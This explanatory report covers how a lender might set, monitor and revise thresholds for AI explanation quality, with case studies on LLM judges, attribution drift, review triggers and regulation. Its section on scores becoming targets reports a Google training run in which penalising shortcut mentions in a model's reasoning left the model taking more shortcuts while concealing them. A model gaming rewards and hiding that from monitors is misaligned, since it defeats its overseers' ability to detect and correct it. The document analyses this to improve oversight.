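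Such rules need enough cases from each group. Nerini and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 explanations for a first assessment and 200 to 500 before production use. If the lender samples 500 letters at random, a group that makes up 5% of applicants will supply only about 25. With a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error for that group would be about 16 percentage points. Sampling 200 letters from the group would reduce it to about 5.5 points. The lender would then have to give those letters less weight when it calculates the overall pass rate, because the group would be overrepresented in the sample.

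### Why thresholds from different places may not compare

A committee may not be able to avoid this work by copying another firm's threshold. Quigley and Maynard, who study how words in an AI system acquire meaning, argue that thresholds can be compared only when the standards, metrics, scales and populations allow it, and that the smaller of two error limits may be the weaker requirement. Their argument applies equally to thresholds for explanations.

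Take the stability score that Nerini and colleagues use. In its basic form, it measures the distance between two explanations of the same case:

stability = 1 − (distance between the explanations after scaling each to length 1) / 2

Suppose one run gives the $15,000 applicant 7.8 points for debt and 7.2 for missed payments, and the next run swaps those two figures but leaves the other contributions the same. The stability score is 0.96, which Nerini and colleagues would call suitable for regulatory reporting, but the main reason in the refusal letter has changed. A firm that requires 0.95 on this scale may be less strict than one that requires both runs to give the same main reason in 90% of cases.

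The population matters even when two firms use the same formula. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between judges, subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges agree on 90% of explanations. If each judge accepts half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each accepts 90%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. On the widely used Landis–Koch scale, the first result is "substantial" and the second "moderate", although the judges agreed equally often. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that this scale comes from behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority over AI evaluation. It proposes thresholds that depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

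Task results have the same problem, because they depend on how hard the test cases are. Catching 70% of planted errors is a weak result if every error is a misplaced decimal point, but a strong one if the errors are as subtle as a three-week-old car-loan record. A lender that adopts a threshold from elsewhere should therefore use the same formula, test cases and type of participant, or run its own trial.

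### The case against a fixed number

The strongest critics think no method gives a cut-off real authority. The education researcher Gene Glass made this argument about examinations in *Standards and Criteria* (1977). *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, quotes his view that attempts to set standards are either "blatantly arbitrary" or follow from arbitrary premises. The lender's calculation fits that description fairly well, because the faithfulness cut-off follows from the 70%, which in turn follows from somebody's estimate of what a wrong refusal costs.

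A fixed threshold also creates problems. It separates scores that are almost equal, and it gives suppliers a target they may reach without helping any officer. A score such as 0.81 can also discourage a committee from asking what the explanation leaves out.

Other measurement specialists, including James Popham, replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. A committee can explain its judgement, test it against evidence and apply it consistently to every supplier. This convincingly answers the claim that all cut-offs are equally bad. The lender's 0.8 would be much easier to defend than a number chosen because it was round, even though both involve judgement.

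A committee that refuses to set a number still has to decide which screens to approve. Suppose it approves a screen in March after officers using it catch 62% of errors, then rejects another in June at 65%. It has in effect applied two different standards without writing either down. The rejected supplier can't tell what to improve, and an auditor can't tell whether the committee had new evidence in June or just different members.

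Whether an imperfect cut-off is better than none also depends on its use. *Standard setting issues and methods* considers the question separately for diagnosing pupils' difficulties, certifying pupils and evaluating teaching programmes. Similarly, a data scientist at the lender looking for faults in an explanation method learns more from the full range of scores than from a pass or fail. The committee needs a rule because it has to approve or reject the system.

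The rule can still allow for uncertainty. The committee could approve a screen if the whole confidence interval is above 70%, reject it if the whole interval is below, and order a larger trial otherwise. The result of 75 in 100 would lead to a larger trial, which is better than treating it as a clear pass. Quigley and Maynard recommend tying each limit to the consequences of error and fixing it before anyone sees the results. The lender should record the date, the metric, the test cases, the assumed costs and any member's objection beside the limit. Anyone who later proposes a different cut-off will have to say which entry has changed.

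## When a low score should start a review

Suppose the committee has set a minimum faithfulness score of 0.8. If one explanation scores 0.55, a senior officer can take over that application in a few minutes. If 600 of the week's 2,000 explanations score below 0.8, the senior officers can't take over all those applications, and the cause is probably a fault in the model, the data or the explanation software. The lender therefore needs two kinds of trigger: a case trigger, which acts on one application before anybody relies on its explanation, and a system trigger, which acts on a rate or trend across many applications.

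| Response | What the lender does | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Generates the explanation again | Case |
| Withhold | Hides the recommendation and explanation from the loan officer | Case |
| Send to a person | Has a senior officer decide the application | Case |
| Restrict | Stops using the model for some applications, such as loans above $10,000 | System |
| Halt | Stops using the model altogether | System |

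A retry takes little effort, but it only suits faults that vary between attempts, such as a badly drafted letter. It is a poor response to unstable attributions. If LIME produces a different main reason on each run, rerunning it until the score improves only selects a run that scored well by chance.

Halting the model can do more harm than the fault itself. If the model is right in 90% of cases and officers working alone are right in 70%, a halt would add 400 wrong decisions a week. A low explanation score doesn't show that the recommendations are wrong, so the lender should usually investigate or restrict the model's use first. It should halt the model only on stronger evidence, such as a test in which changing only the postcode changes who gets a loan.

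### Learning which explanations to reject

A minimum faithfulness score would let through an explanation that is faithful but makes no sense to the officer. REX, the program that withholds a prediction when its explanation looks poor, learns from examples instead:

1. Software produces SHAP attributions for past cases and measures the faithfulness and stability of each explanation.
2. People label each explanation good or poor. They can also flag inputs whose contribution looks wrong.
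3. Software makes extra examples by slightly altering contributions that shouldn't affect the label, such as the flagged ones in an explanation that people still called good.
4. A simple classifier learns to predict the label from the attributions and the two measurements.
5. When a new explanation scores below the cut-off, REX withholds it along with the prediction, and a person decides the case.

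Stradiotti and colleagues measured how often REX scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one. With simulated labels on five datasets, it did so between 67% and 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's confidence in its own prediction was a much worse guide. On sleep recordings, it ranked the good explanation higher only 24% of the time, so poor explanations tended to accompany the more confident predictions. A lender that already sends applications to senior officers when the model is uncertain can't assume that this will also catch bad explanations.

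The highest of these results are less impressive than they look because the simulated labels depended partly on faithfulness and stability, which REX also receives as inputs. Part of its task was therefore to recover the labelling rule from the same scores used to create the labels.

A test with people was harder. Football fans rated explanations of a model that estimates whether a shot will become a goal, with five people rating each explanation. REX achieved 64%, and the best alternative 53%. The 64% may be too high, because the researchers had removed explanations on which raters strongly disagreed, and a lender can't leave out its contested cases. After this and other checks, 718 of the 1,050 explanations remained.

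The fans rated how well each explanation matched the one they would have given, so their scores measure agreement rather than accuracy. The difference matters most when a model has learned something objectionable. In data on reoffending, the simulated labels counted an explanation as poor if it gave any weight to sex or race. Such an explanation may be faithful, in which case the fault is in the model. Withholding it protects one person from one prediction, but the model goes on using race for everybody else. The lender should therefore keep every rejected explanation and record why it failed. If 30 rejections in a week show the model relying on postcodes, the committee has grounds to restrict the model.

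### Three retries at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system in which a language model writes a sentence linking a recommended title to something the member has watched. Another language model, the judge, checks the sentence against three essential criteria and gives a reason for any failure. The software adds that reason to the instructions for the next draft. If the sentence still fails after three retries, the software drops it.

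The judge's reasons therefore have to be right as well as its verdicts, since a wrong reason would lead to the wrong changes in the next draft. When people and the judge both reject an example, another model compares their reasons, and the researchers revise the judge's instructions where the reasons differ. On 300 pairs of reasons, this model agreed with human raters 98.6% of the time about whether the reasons matched.

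During a five-week test, the system handled hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, at a cost of a few thousand dollars, and passed more than 75% of them. In a separate trial of four writing models, the three strong ones gained at least 80% of the achievable improvement within three or four retries. Fewer than half of the weakest model's explanations were accepted, even after 12 retries. If first drafts start failing more often, the lender should look for a fault in the writing model before allowing more retries.

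Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts, and the writing model produces four bad drafts in a row. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

A lender that copies this system should check explanations that passed after a retry separately from those that passed on the first try. Netflix does this in a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, which also includes some that the software dropped.

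Members who saw explanations had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play than members who saw none. Their viewing also shifted by 0.2% towards titles they hadn't watched. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test doesn't show how much the judge contributed. The judge receives the sentence and information about the titles, but not the recommender's calculation. It can check whether two films are both holiday romances, but not whether that similarity caused the recommendation.

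Netflix loses little when it drops a sentence about a film, but a lender that has to give reasons for a refusal can't leave them out. If four drafts of a refusal letter fail, the lender should pass the letter to a person. If it refuses 600 applicants a week and a quarter of the letters fail all four drafts, staff will have 150 letters to write each week.

Netflix also has a system trigger for the judge itself. At least three people rate each explanation in the weekly sample, and their majority verdict serves as the right answer. An alert follows if the judge's score falls below this limit:

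limit = average score of the raters − 2 × standard deviation of their scores

If three raters score 92%, 90% and 88%, the limit is 86%. If they score 95%, 85% and 75%, it falls to 65%. The lower limit avoids attributing a difficult week to a fault in the judge, but it also makes the trigger least sensitive when raters disagree most. The judge stayed above the limit throughout the test, so the retraining that should follow an alert has not been tried in live use.

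### Drift in the inputs a model relies on

Attribution drift is a change over time in which inputs a deployed model relies on most. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains how Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a monitoring tool, measures it. The tool ranks the inputs by their average attribution in live data and compares that order with the order in the training data:

score = Σ aᵢ / log₂(i + 1) in the live order, divided by the same sum in the training order

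Here i is a position in the ranking and aᵢ is the training attribution of the input in that position. The tool raises an alert when the score is below 0.90. AWS's example is a hypothetical college admissions model with three inputs:

| Position | Divisor | Training order | Live order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | SAT score: 0.70 / 1.000 = 0.700 | Class rank: 0.05 / 1.000 = 0.050 |
| 2 | 1.585 | Grades: 0.50 / 1.585 = 0.315 | Grades: 0.50 / 1.585 = 0.315 |
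| 3 | 2.000 | Class rank: 0.05 / 2.000 = 0.025 | SAT score: 0.70 / 2.000 = 0.350 |
| **Total** | | **1.040** | **0.715** |

The score is 0.715 / 1.040 = 0.69, well below the alert level of 0.90. The order has reversed completely, so 0.69 is the lowest score these inputs can produce. Because scores can only range from 0.69 to 1, an alert level of 0.90 is less demanding than it would be on a scale that started at zero. If only the SAT score and grades had swapped places, the score would have been 0.93 and the tool would not have raised an alert. A lender could also get no alert if missed payments replaced debt as the model's most important input.

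The formula also ignores the size of the live attributions and uses only their order. If the live values were 0.41 for the SAT score, 0.40 for grades and 0.39 for class rank, the score would be 1, even though class rank had gone from almost irrelevant to nearly as important as the others. If the training attributions were all equal, every order would score 1 and the alert could never fire.

AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* shows that the log gives one score for all the inputs and doesn't name which input's attribution changed, so whoever receives an alert has to find the cause from other data. The sample messages describe scores of 0.76 and 0.73 as exceeding the threshold of 0.9, but the alert fires because they are below it. Amazon closed the monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it.

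Drift does not measure explanation quality. If interest rates rise and more applicants carry heavy debts, debt may become the model's main input, and faithful explanations should show this. The alert would then be a reason to check whether the model still predicts defaults well. An explanation method that has been wrong since the first day can also show no drift. After an alert, the lender should compare the live applications with the training data and rerun its faithfulness tests before deciding whether the model, the applicants or the explanations have changed.

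### TRACE, a system of forecasts and triggers

Pathak proposes a fuller set of system triggers in TRACE, with a year of figures from the fraud model that processes 50,000 transactions a day. TRACE starts with a quality score for each explanation:

quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × consistency

Coverage is how much of the prediction's variance the eight largest SHAP values account for. Agreement is Kendall's tau between the SHAP and LIME rankings, and consistency is how similar the explanations of comparable transactions are from week to week. A decision counts as "explainability debt" if no available method produces an explanation of it scoring at least 0.75. The debt score is the share of such decisions in a weekly sample of 500, and its limit is 0.25.

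A straight line fitted to the weekly debt scores gives a forecast:

week of breach = (0.25 − value of the line at week 0) / weekly rise

A daily check covers important groups, such as transactions above $10,000. It takes 100 decisions from the group and fails if even one has a quality score below 0.90. An escalation formula then combines the three results:

risk = a × (debt score / 0.25) + b × (1 if a daily check fails, otherwise 0) + c × (weekly rise / alert rate)

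The last term is zero if the debt score is falling. When risk reaches 1, important decisions go to human review and staff choose a remedy. They can restrict the model at once, add another explanation method within days, retrain the model over weeks, or replace it with a more readable one over months. TRACE also checks whether the distribution of any input has changed, and experts report each month whether they find the explanations acceptable.

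Monitoring an overall rate, its trend and the most important group separately is a sensible plan. Pathak's evidence that it works is much weaker. These are the figures for the year:

| Week | Debt score | Daily check above $10,000 | Stated weekly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | Pass | – |
| 13 | 0.14 | Pass | 0.003 |
| 26 | 0.17 | Pass | 0.008 |
| 39 | 0.20 | Fail | 0.008 |
| 42 | 0.19 | Fail | 0.007 |
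| 52 (audit) | 0.23 | Fail | – |

Pathak's main claim is that the forecast at week 26 predicted a breach in week 50, close to the actual breach in week 52. But there was no breach in week 52, because the debt score was 0.23, below the limit of 0.25. The auditors carried out an audit that week, on a date set by their own calendar.

The stated rise of 0.008 a week doesn't fit the table either. The score rose by 0.12 in 51 weeks, or about 0.0024 a week. At the stated rate, it would have reached 0.52 by the audit. Starting from 0.17 in week 26, the breach would come in week 36 at the stated rate and in about week 60 at the table's rate. The forecasting formula gives week 50 at the stated rate only if the line starts at −0.15, which is impossible for a share of decisions. With that start, Pathak's 95% confidence interval for the rise, 0.006 to 0.010, would put the breach between weeks 40 and 67,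 not the stated 48 to 54.

Pathak claims that transactions above $10,000 account for 0.18 of the final debt score of 0.23. That doesn't fit their 12% share of volume, and the sampling method doesn't explain it either. The weekly sample deliberately oversamples these transactions, so they make up about 47% of it. At the stated failure rate of 62%, they would have contributed 0.29, which is more than the whole score.

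The escalation formula can't be tested, because Pathak doesn't state its three weights or the alert rate. With weights of one third each, an alert rate of 0.008 gives a risk of 0.93 in week 39 and nothing happens, while an alert rate of 0.004 gives a risk of 1.27 and the model's most important decisions go to people. TRACE is also supposed to escalate whenever a daily check fails, whatever the debt score. The formula guarantees this only if b is at least 1, in which case the other two terms make no difference on days when the check fails.

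Staff restricted the model in week 42, but this had no clear effect. At the audit, the daily check was still failing and the debt score had risen by 0.04. Pathak's target of less than 0.05 is an aspiration that the case study never reached. The paper also wrongly dates the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, although the EU had already postponed them.

### False alarms

TRACE's daily check would fail most of the time even in a system that most committees would accept. If 1% of explanations fall short, the chance that at least one of 100 does is:

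1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The lender could instead allow up to three failures in the 100:

| True share that falls short | Days with an alert if all 100 must pass | Days with an alert if three may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | Almost none |
| 1% | 63% | 2% |
| 5% | 99% | 74% |
| 10% | Almost all | 99% |

If the committee accepts a 1% shortfall but wants to be alerted to a 5% shortfall, the second rule is much better. It gives a false alarm about once in eight weeks of daily checks and has a 93% chance of detecting a 5% shortfall within two days. With the strict rule, staff would probably stop reading the alerts within a month.

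The standard of 0.90 makes TRACE's check stricter still. Even with perfect coverage and consistency, an explanation needs a Kendall's tau of at least 0.67, so when SHAP and LIME rank five inputs, they can order only one pair differently. If all 100 explanations must meet this standard, the check will probably fail every day in most real systems, and it would report a difference between two methods as a failure to explain.

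Weekly rates vary by chance too. In a simple random sample of 500, a debt score of 0.23 has a margin of error of 0.037, so the true rate could be on either side of the 0.25 limit. The lender's own trigger is a review after any week in which stability falls below 90%. With 200 explanations a week and a true rate steady at 92%, about 12% of weeks will fall below 90% by chance, causing about six unnecessary reviews a year.

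Requiring two low weeks in a row would reduce false alarms to fewer than one a year, but it would add a week's delay when the fault is real. The lender can avoid most of that delay by adding an immediate trigger at a much lower level, such as 80%, which chance alone would almost never produce. The delay matters less for a review that takes an analyst two days than for a restriction that stops the lender from making certain loans, so a committee could reasonably start a review after one bad week and restrict the model after two.

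### Reviewers' time and skill

Sending a case to a person only helps if the person decides it better than the model would have. Suppose the model is right in 80% of 2,000 applications, and a trigger sends 600 of them to senior officers. The model is right in 84% of the other 1,400, so it would have been right in about 71% of the 600. If the senior officers are right in 90% of those cases, overall accuracy rises to 86%. If they are right in 65%, it falls to 78%, and the lender also has to pay for the 600 reviews.

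Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much depends on this figure. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system also stated its confidence, and answers below a cut-off would go to a clinician. Their measure of reliability is:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

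Each cut-off was chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half. Without review, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy, 72.5% and 72.8%. Reaching a target of 76% required reviewing 29.6% of Sonnet 5's answers and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's, because GPT-5.4's confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong.

However, no clinician reviewed any answers, and Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time. When they lowered this to 80%, the share of answers needing review, averaged across all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, a person had to review every answer. The highest target that any system could meet while handling some cases alone was 77.5%.

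These results are about stated confidence, not explanation scores, but the arithmetic is the same for any case trigger. Assuming a constant success rate may also be too optimistic, as Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge, because a trigger tends to select difficult cases. An officer who takes over an application because its explanation was poor also has to work without a good one. The lender can measure its reviewers' success rate by adding past applications with known errors to their queue, matched in difficulty to the live ones.

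The lender also has to plan for more reviews than its senior officers can handle. If they can review 100 applications a week and the trigger sends them 600, 2,000 applicants will be waiting after four weeks. Officers may start to approve recommendations without reading the documents. The lender should count a surge in rejected explanations as a system trigger and look for a common cause instead of working through the cases one by one. Until it finds the cause, senior officers could take the largest loans while ordinary loan officers decide the rest from the documents, without seeing the model's recommendation.

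## Who should revise thresholds, and on what grounds

Senior officers who face 600 rejected explanations a week could clear most of the queue without fixing anything, by persuading the committee to lower the minimum faithfulness score. If 500 of the 600 score between 0.7 and 0.8, a minimum of 0.7 would leave 100 reviews a week, which is all the senior officers can handle. But loan officers would then receive 500 explanations a week that the committee had considered too poor to use.

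A threshold sometimes needs to change. The committee based its minimum on a trial with particular officers, a particular model and estimates of what errors and reviews cost. Two years later, the lender may have a new model and many new officers, and applicants may have new legal rights, so the old minimum could be much too strict or too lenient. However, a threshold that is easy to change gives little protection, because the lender can lower it whenever it is about to fall short.

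### Good and bad reasons for a change

| What has changed | Example at the lender | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on outcomes | A new trial shows that officers catch more errors than before | Repeat the original calculation with the new figures |
| The metric | The data team adopts a better removal test | Find the equivalent cut-off on archived cases, then run a new trial |
| The population | Many self-employed people start to apply | Test officers on applications from the new group |
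| The law | A court gives more applicants a right to reasons | Meet the new minimum, and keep any stricter standard that other evidence supports |
| Only the result | The lender is about to miss its threshold | Keep the threshold and look for the cause |

New evidence can justify a lower threshold. For larger loans, the lender's minimum was 0.8 because a $35 review saved $60 on average when the score was between 0.6 and 0.8. If training then raises officers' catch rate in that band from 60% to 75%, the calculation becomes:

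saving = 20% × (90% − 75%) × $1,000 = $30

A review now costs more than it saves, so the minimum could fall to 0.6. But if the 75% catch rate comes from a trial with only 100 errors, the true saving per review could be from about $13 to $47. Reviews break even at a catch rate of 72.5%, and the lender would need about 1,150 errors to be confident that officers are above that rate.

A change in the population justifies a new trial, but rarely justifies accepting worse results. Suppose officers catch 72% of the model's errors for salaried applicants but only 50% for self-employed applicants, whose applications account for 30% of the errors. The overall rate is about 65%, below the required 70%. A wrong refusal harms a self-employed person at least as much as a salaried one, so the committee should keep the 70% threshold and have officers decide self-employed applications without the model until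 the screen improves. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, banks should similarly monitor how new products, clients and market conditions affect a model.

A change in the law can remove a legal reason for a threshold without removing the other reasons. In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and 2011 guidance on model risk. A bank that had cited either document to justify a threshold needs a new justification, but the withdrawal didn't change how well its officers catch errors. Similarly, the EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems doesn't make wrong refusals less harmful.

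People who want a threshold changed for convenience rarely say so. They are more likely to cite the cost of reviews, which may be a good argument if that cost has doubled since the committee set the threshold, but not if it hasn't changed. The committee should therefore ask which facts or assumptions behind the original threshold have changed, and whether anybody would have proposed the revision if the lender had been passing comfortably.

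### Keeping the same standard with a new metric

Suppose the data team replaces its faithfulness metric with one that handles related inputs better. Both metrics run from 0 to 1, so the committee keeps its minimum of 0.80 and records that the standard hasn't changed. The team then applies both metrics to the same 1,000 archived explanations:

| Metric and minimum | Explanations that fail |
|---|---|
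| Old metric, 0.80 | 200 |
| New metric, 0.80 | 340 |
| New metric, 0.74 | 200 |

The old minimum of 0.80 failed 20% of the archive. On the new metric, the 20th percentile is 0.74, so a minimum of 0.74 would fail the same share. By keeping 0.80, the committee has tightened its standard without announcing it, and perhaps without noticing. At 2,000 applications a week, failures would rise from 400 to 680, and staff might waste days looking for a fault in the model.

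The team should use the same archived cases for both metrics. If it compared last year's scores on the old metric with this week's scores on the new one, a change in the applicants could look like a difference between the metrics. The match is approximate, because a failure rate of 20% in a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

A new metric can match the old failure rate but fail different explanations. For example, 140 of the 200 old failures might also fail the new metric, while 60 now pass and 60 others fail for the first time. The team should examine those 120 explanations to see what changing the metric does in practice. If the 60 that now pass contain obvious mistakes, the new metric may be worse than the old one.

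Even a well-matched threshold keeps any error in the old standard. If the old metric missed many poor explanations, a 20% failure rate was too low, and the committee may well want to fail 34%. It should then announce that the standard is stricter and plan for the extra reviews. A minimum score of 0.74 is reasonable until a trial shows how many errors officers catch at different scores on the new metric.

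### When a score becomes a target

A score is a useful guide to quality only while the two rise and fall together. If a supplier's payment depends on the score, the cheapest way to raise it may not improve the explanations. This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

For example, the lender might pay its supplier a bonus when SHAP and LIME rank the inputs in nearly the same order. The supplier could then combine the inputs into three broad groups, such as "financial circumstances" and "employment". With fewer items to rank, the two methods would agree more, but officers could no longer see that the debt figure was the one to check against the bank statement.

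Training can have a similar effect on a language model's written reasoning. Google accidentally allowed a penalty for taking shortcuts to apply to a model's reasoning during a small training run. A shortcut here is a way to score well on a task without properly doing it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

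| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Somebody who counted only the suspicious terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, the number that the model took without mention roughly quadrupled:

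1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though not that it caused the rise in shortcuts. The run wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

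The lender should follow the same rule. If a language model's reasoning mentions an applicant's postcode, the lender should investigate how the model uses postcodes. Training the model until the mentions stop could leave the influence in place and remove the evidence of it.

A threshold can also need review when the score hasn't changed. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which wasn't known when Google released it because the test for this didn't exist yet. A lender could have set a minimum disclosure rate for that model in good faith, and after the new test it would have reason to ask whether a high rate still meant much.

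The lender can check once a year whether its faithfulness score still predicts how many errors officers catch. In the first trial, officers caught 40%, 60% and 75% of errors in the three faithfulness bands. If a later trial gives 58%, 60% and 61%, the score no longer distinguishes useful explanations from useless ones. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.9 wouldn't help, so the committee should replace the metric.

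### Existing rules for changing thresholds

Few existing rules deal with thresholds for explanations in particular, but several deal with changes to AI systems and their performance standards:

| Area | Who sets the threshold | Who has to agree to a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices with a change plan | The manufacturer, with the regulator's authorisation | The regulator |
| US bank models | The bank | Whoever the bank's policy names |
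| Credit models under the EU AI Act | Mainly the provider | Usually only the provider |
| AI developers' safety frameworks | The developer | The developer |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the strictest arrangement. A manufacturer applying to sell an AI-enabled device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer must set acceptance criteria for the tests in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan and meets the criteria.

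Suppose a plan allows a company to retrain its scan-reading software as long as the new version detects at least 90% of tumours. If the new version detects 88%, the company can't lower the criterion to 88% and release it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change that can't meet the plan's criteria needs a new submission. The company would also need authorisation to change the plan. In a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff recommended sending a summary of changes to a plan and, if possible, a marked-up copy of the old plan.

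The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan. But a company that departs from an authorised plan may be selling an unlawful device, which the FDA can seize. The lender could borrow from this arrangement by listing the updates its data team may make to the explanation screen and the catch rate each new version must reach.

US bank regulators leave much more to the bank. When a model's results persistently fall outside the bank's thresholds, the Federal Reserve's guidance suggests the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. It doesn't suggest moving the threshold, though it allows validation to inform the bank's judgement about what performance is acceptable. It has no procedure for approving a change to the threshold. The guidance isn't enforceable, but regulators can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the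 law.

The OCC (2026) has since published a framework that examiners can use to evaluate banks' AI, including systems for credit decisions and the agents that the April guidance leaves out. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's current name for AI in general. It has parts on performance monitoring, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge, so an examiner could use it to ask why a bank had lowered a threshold.

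Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan, collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment generally don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's approach, except that the provider of a credit model normally carries out the assessment itself. The lender could therefore plan a change, make it and judge the result without outside review.

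AI developers have even more freedom over the safety frameworks they write for themselves. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and describe what the developer will do when a model reaches a threshold. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three versions of the company's framework, from May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. Two revisions in 16 months may be reasonable in a field that changes quickly, but outsiders have to compare the versions to tell whether a new model met the same standard as an old one.

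Unusually, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company first had to confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The argument for this is that one company's safeguards prevent less harm if people can get the same capability elsewhere. That argument doesn't apply to the lender, because an applicant it wrongly refuses is no better off when a rival's explanations are also poor.

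### Lender, auditor or regulator

The model makes 400 errors a week. If the lender lowers the required catch rate from 70% to 65%, officers can miss 20 more a week, or about 1,000 a year. The lender would save money on reviews and training, while much of the harm would fall on refused applicants, who have no seat on the committee.

People who want the lender to decide can reply that it knows its officers, applicants and costs better than any outsider, and can act within days when something goes wrong. It is also responsible for the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that official guidelines on model risk emphasise the role of the board and senior management, and that many expect both to understand the models well enough to challenge them. The guidelines also require a model's validators to be independent of its developers.

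The Federal Reserve's guidance describes "effective challenge" as the work of objective experts who have enough independence to criticise a model and enough influence to get it changed. The lender's committee would not meet that description if its members' bonuses depended on the number of loans made. Replacing those members would help, but everyone on the committee would still work for a company that benefits from a lower threshold.

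An independent auditor has less to gain from a lower threshold, although the lender usually chooses and pays the auditor. More seriously, an auditor who sets a threshold in March and checks compliance with it in September is partly checking its own work. Auditors also have no special authority to decide how much harm to applicants is acceptable. They are better placed to check facts, such as whether the cost of a review has doubled or whether a new metric fails the same share of archived cases as the old one.

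A regulator can consider the applicants' losses and hold competing lenders to the same rule. But it may not know that self-employed people have started applying, and approving every change could take months. If a lender found that its minimum was too low, applicants would suffer while the lender waited for permission to raise it.

Regulators' powers can also change with politics. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks. The request concerned risks from AI more than explanations, but lenders have little reason to avoid weak thresholds if examiners can't easily object to them.

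No single body is well suited to all of this work. The lender should be free to raise a threshold on its own. To lower one, the committee should need the auditor's written confirmation of the evidence and should notify the regulator 30 days before the change takes effect. The regulator could then object to the few proposals that worry it without approving the rest. For a small lender that makes only low-value loans, the auditor's confirmation alone may be enough.

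### Safeguards against convenient changes

The division of authority works better with rules for changing thresholds. Four safeguards could help the lender, though each has a weakness.

**Advance rules** set out when the committee may reconsider a threshold. For instance, they might allow it once a year, after a change of metric or law, or when a new trial contradicts the old one, but never while the lender is failing that threshold. This ban would have stopped the senior officers from clearing their queue by lowering the minimum to 0.7. It could also keep the lender on a minimum that is plainly wrong, such as 0.80 on a new metric where the equivalent is 0.74. The rules should therefore allow a temporary exception, with a written reason and an end date 60 days later.

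**Parallel running** applies the old and proposed cut-offs to the same live applications, but only the old one takes effect. Suppose the committee wants to lower the minimum from 0.80 to 0.75, and 150 explanations a week score between the two. Over eight weeks, the lender would collect 1,200 cases that the change would affect. Senior officers would still decide all of them under the old cut-off, so the lender would learn nothing about how well loan officers would decide them. To find out, it could ask loan officers to record a decision on each case before the senior officer sees it, without acting on it.

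Live applications also have no known correct answers, so the lender would have to treat the senior officers' decisions as correct, although those officers catch only 90% of the model's errors. Parallel running is therefore good for measuring how many cases a change affects, but planted errors give a better estimate of the harm.

**Publishing the reasons** for a threshold change makes a weak argument harder to hide. The lender could publish the old and new thresholds, the evidence, the expected effect on applicants and any objection from a committee member, but it should keep its test cases secret. The FDA similarly recommends that public documents about a device summarise the performance requirements in its change plan, without trade secrets. Few applicants would read the lender's notice, but journalists, consumer groups and rival lenders might.

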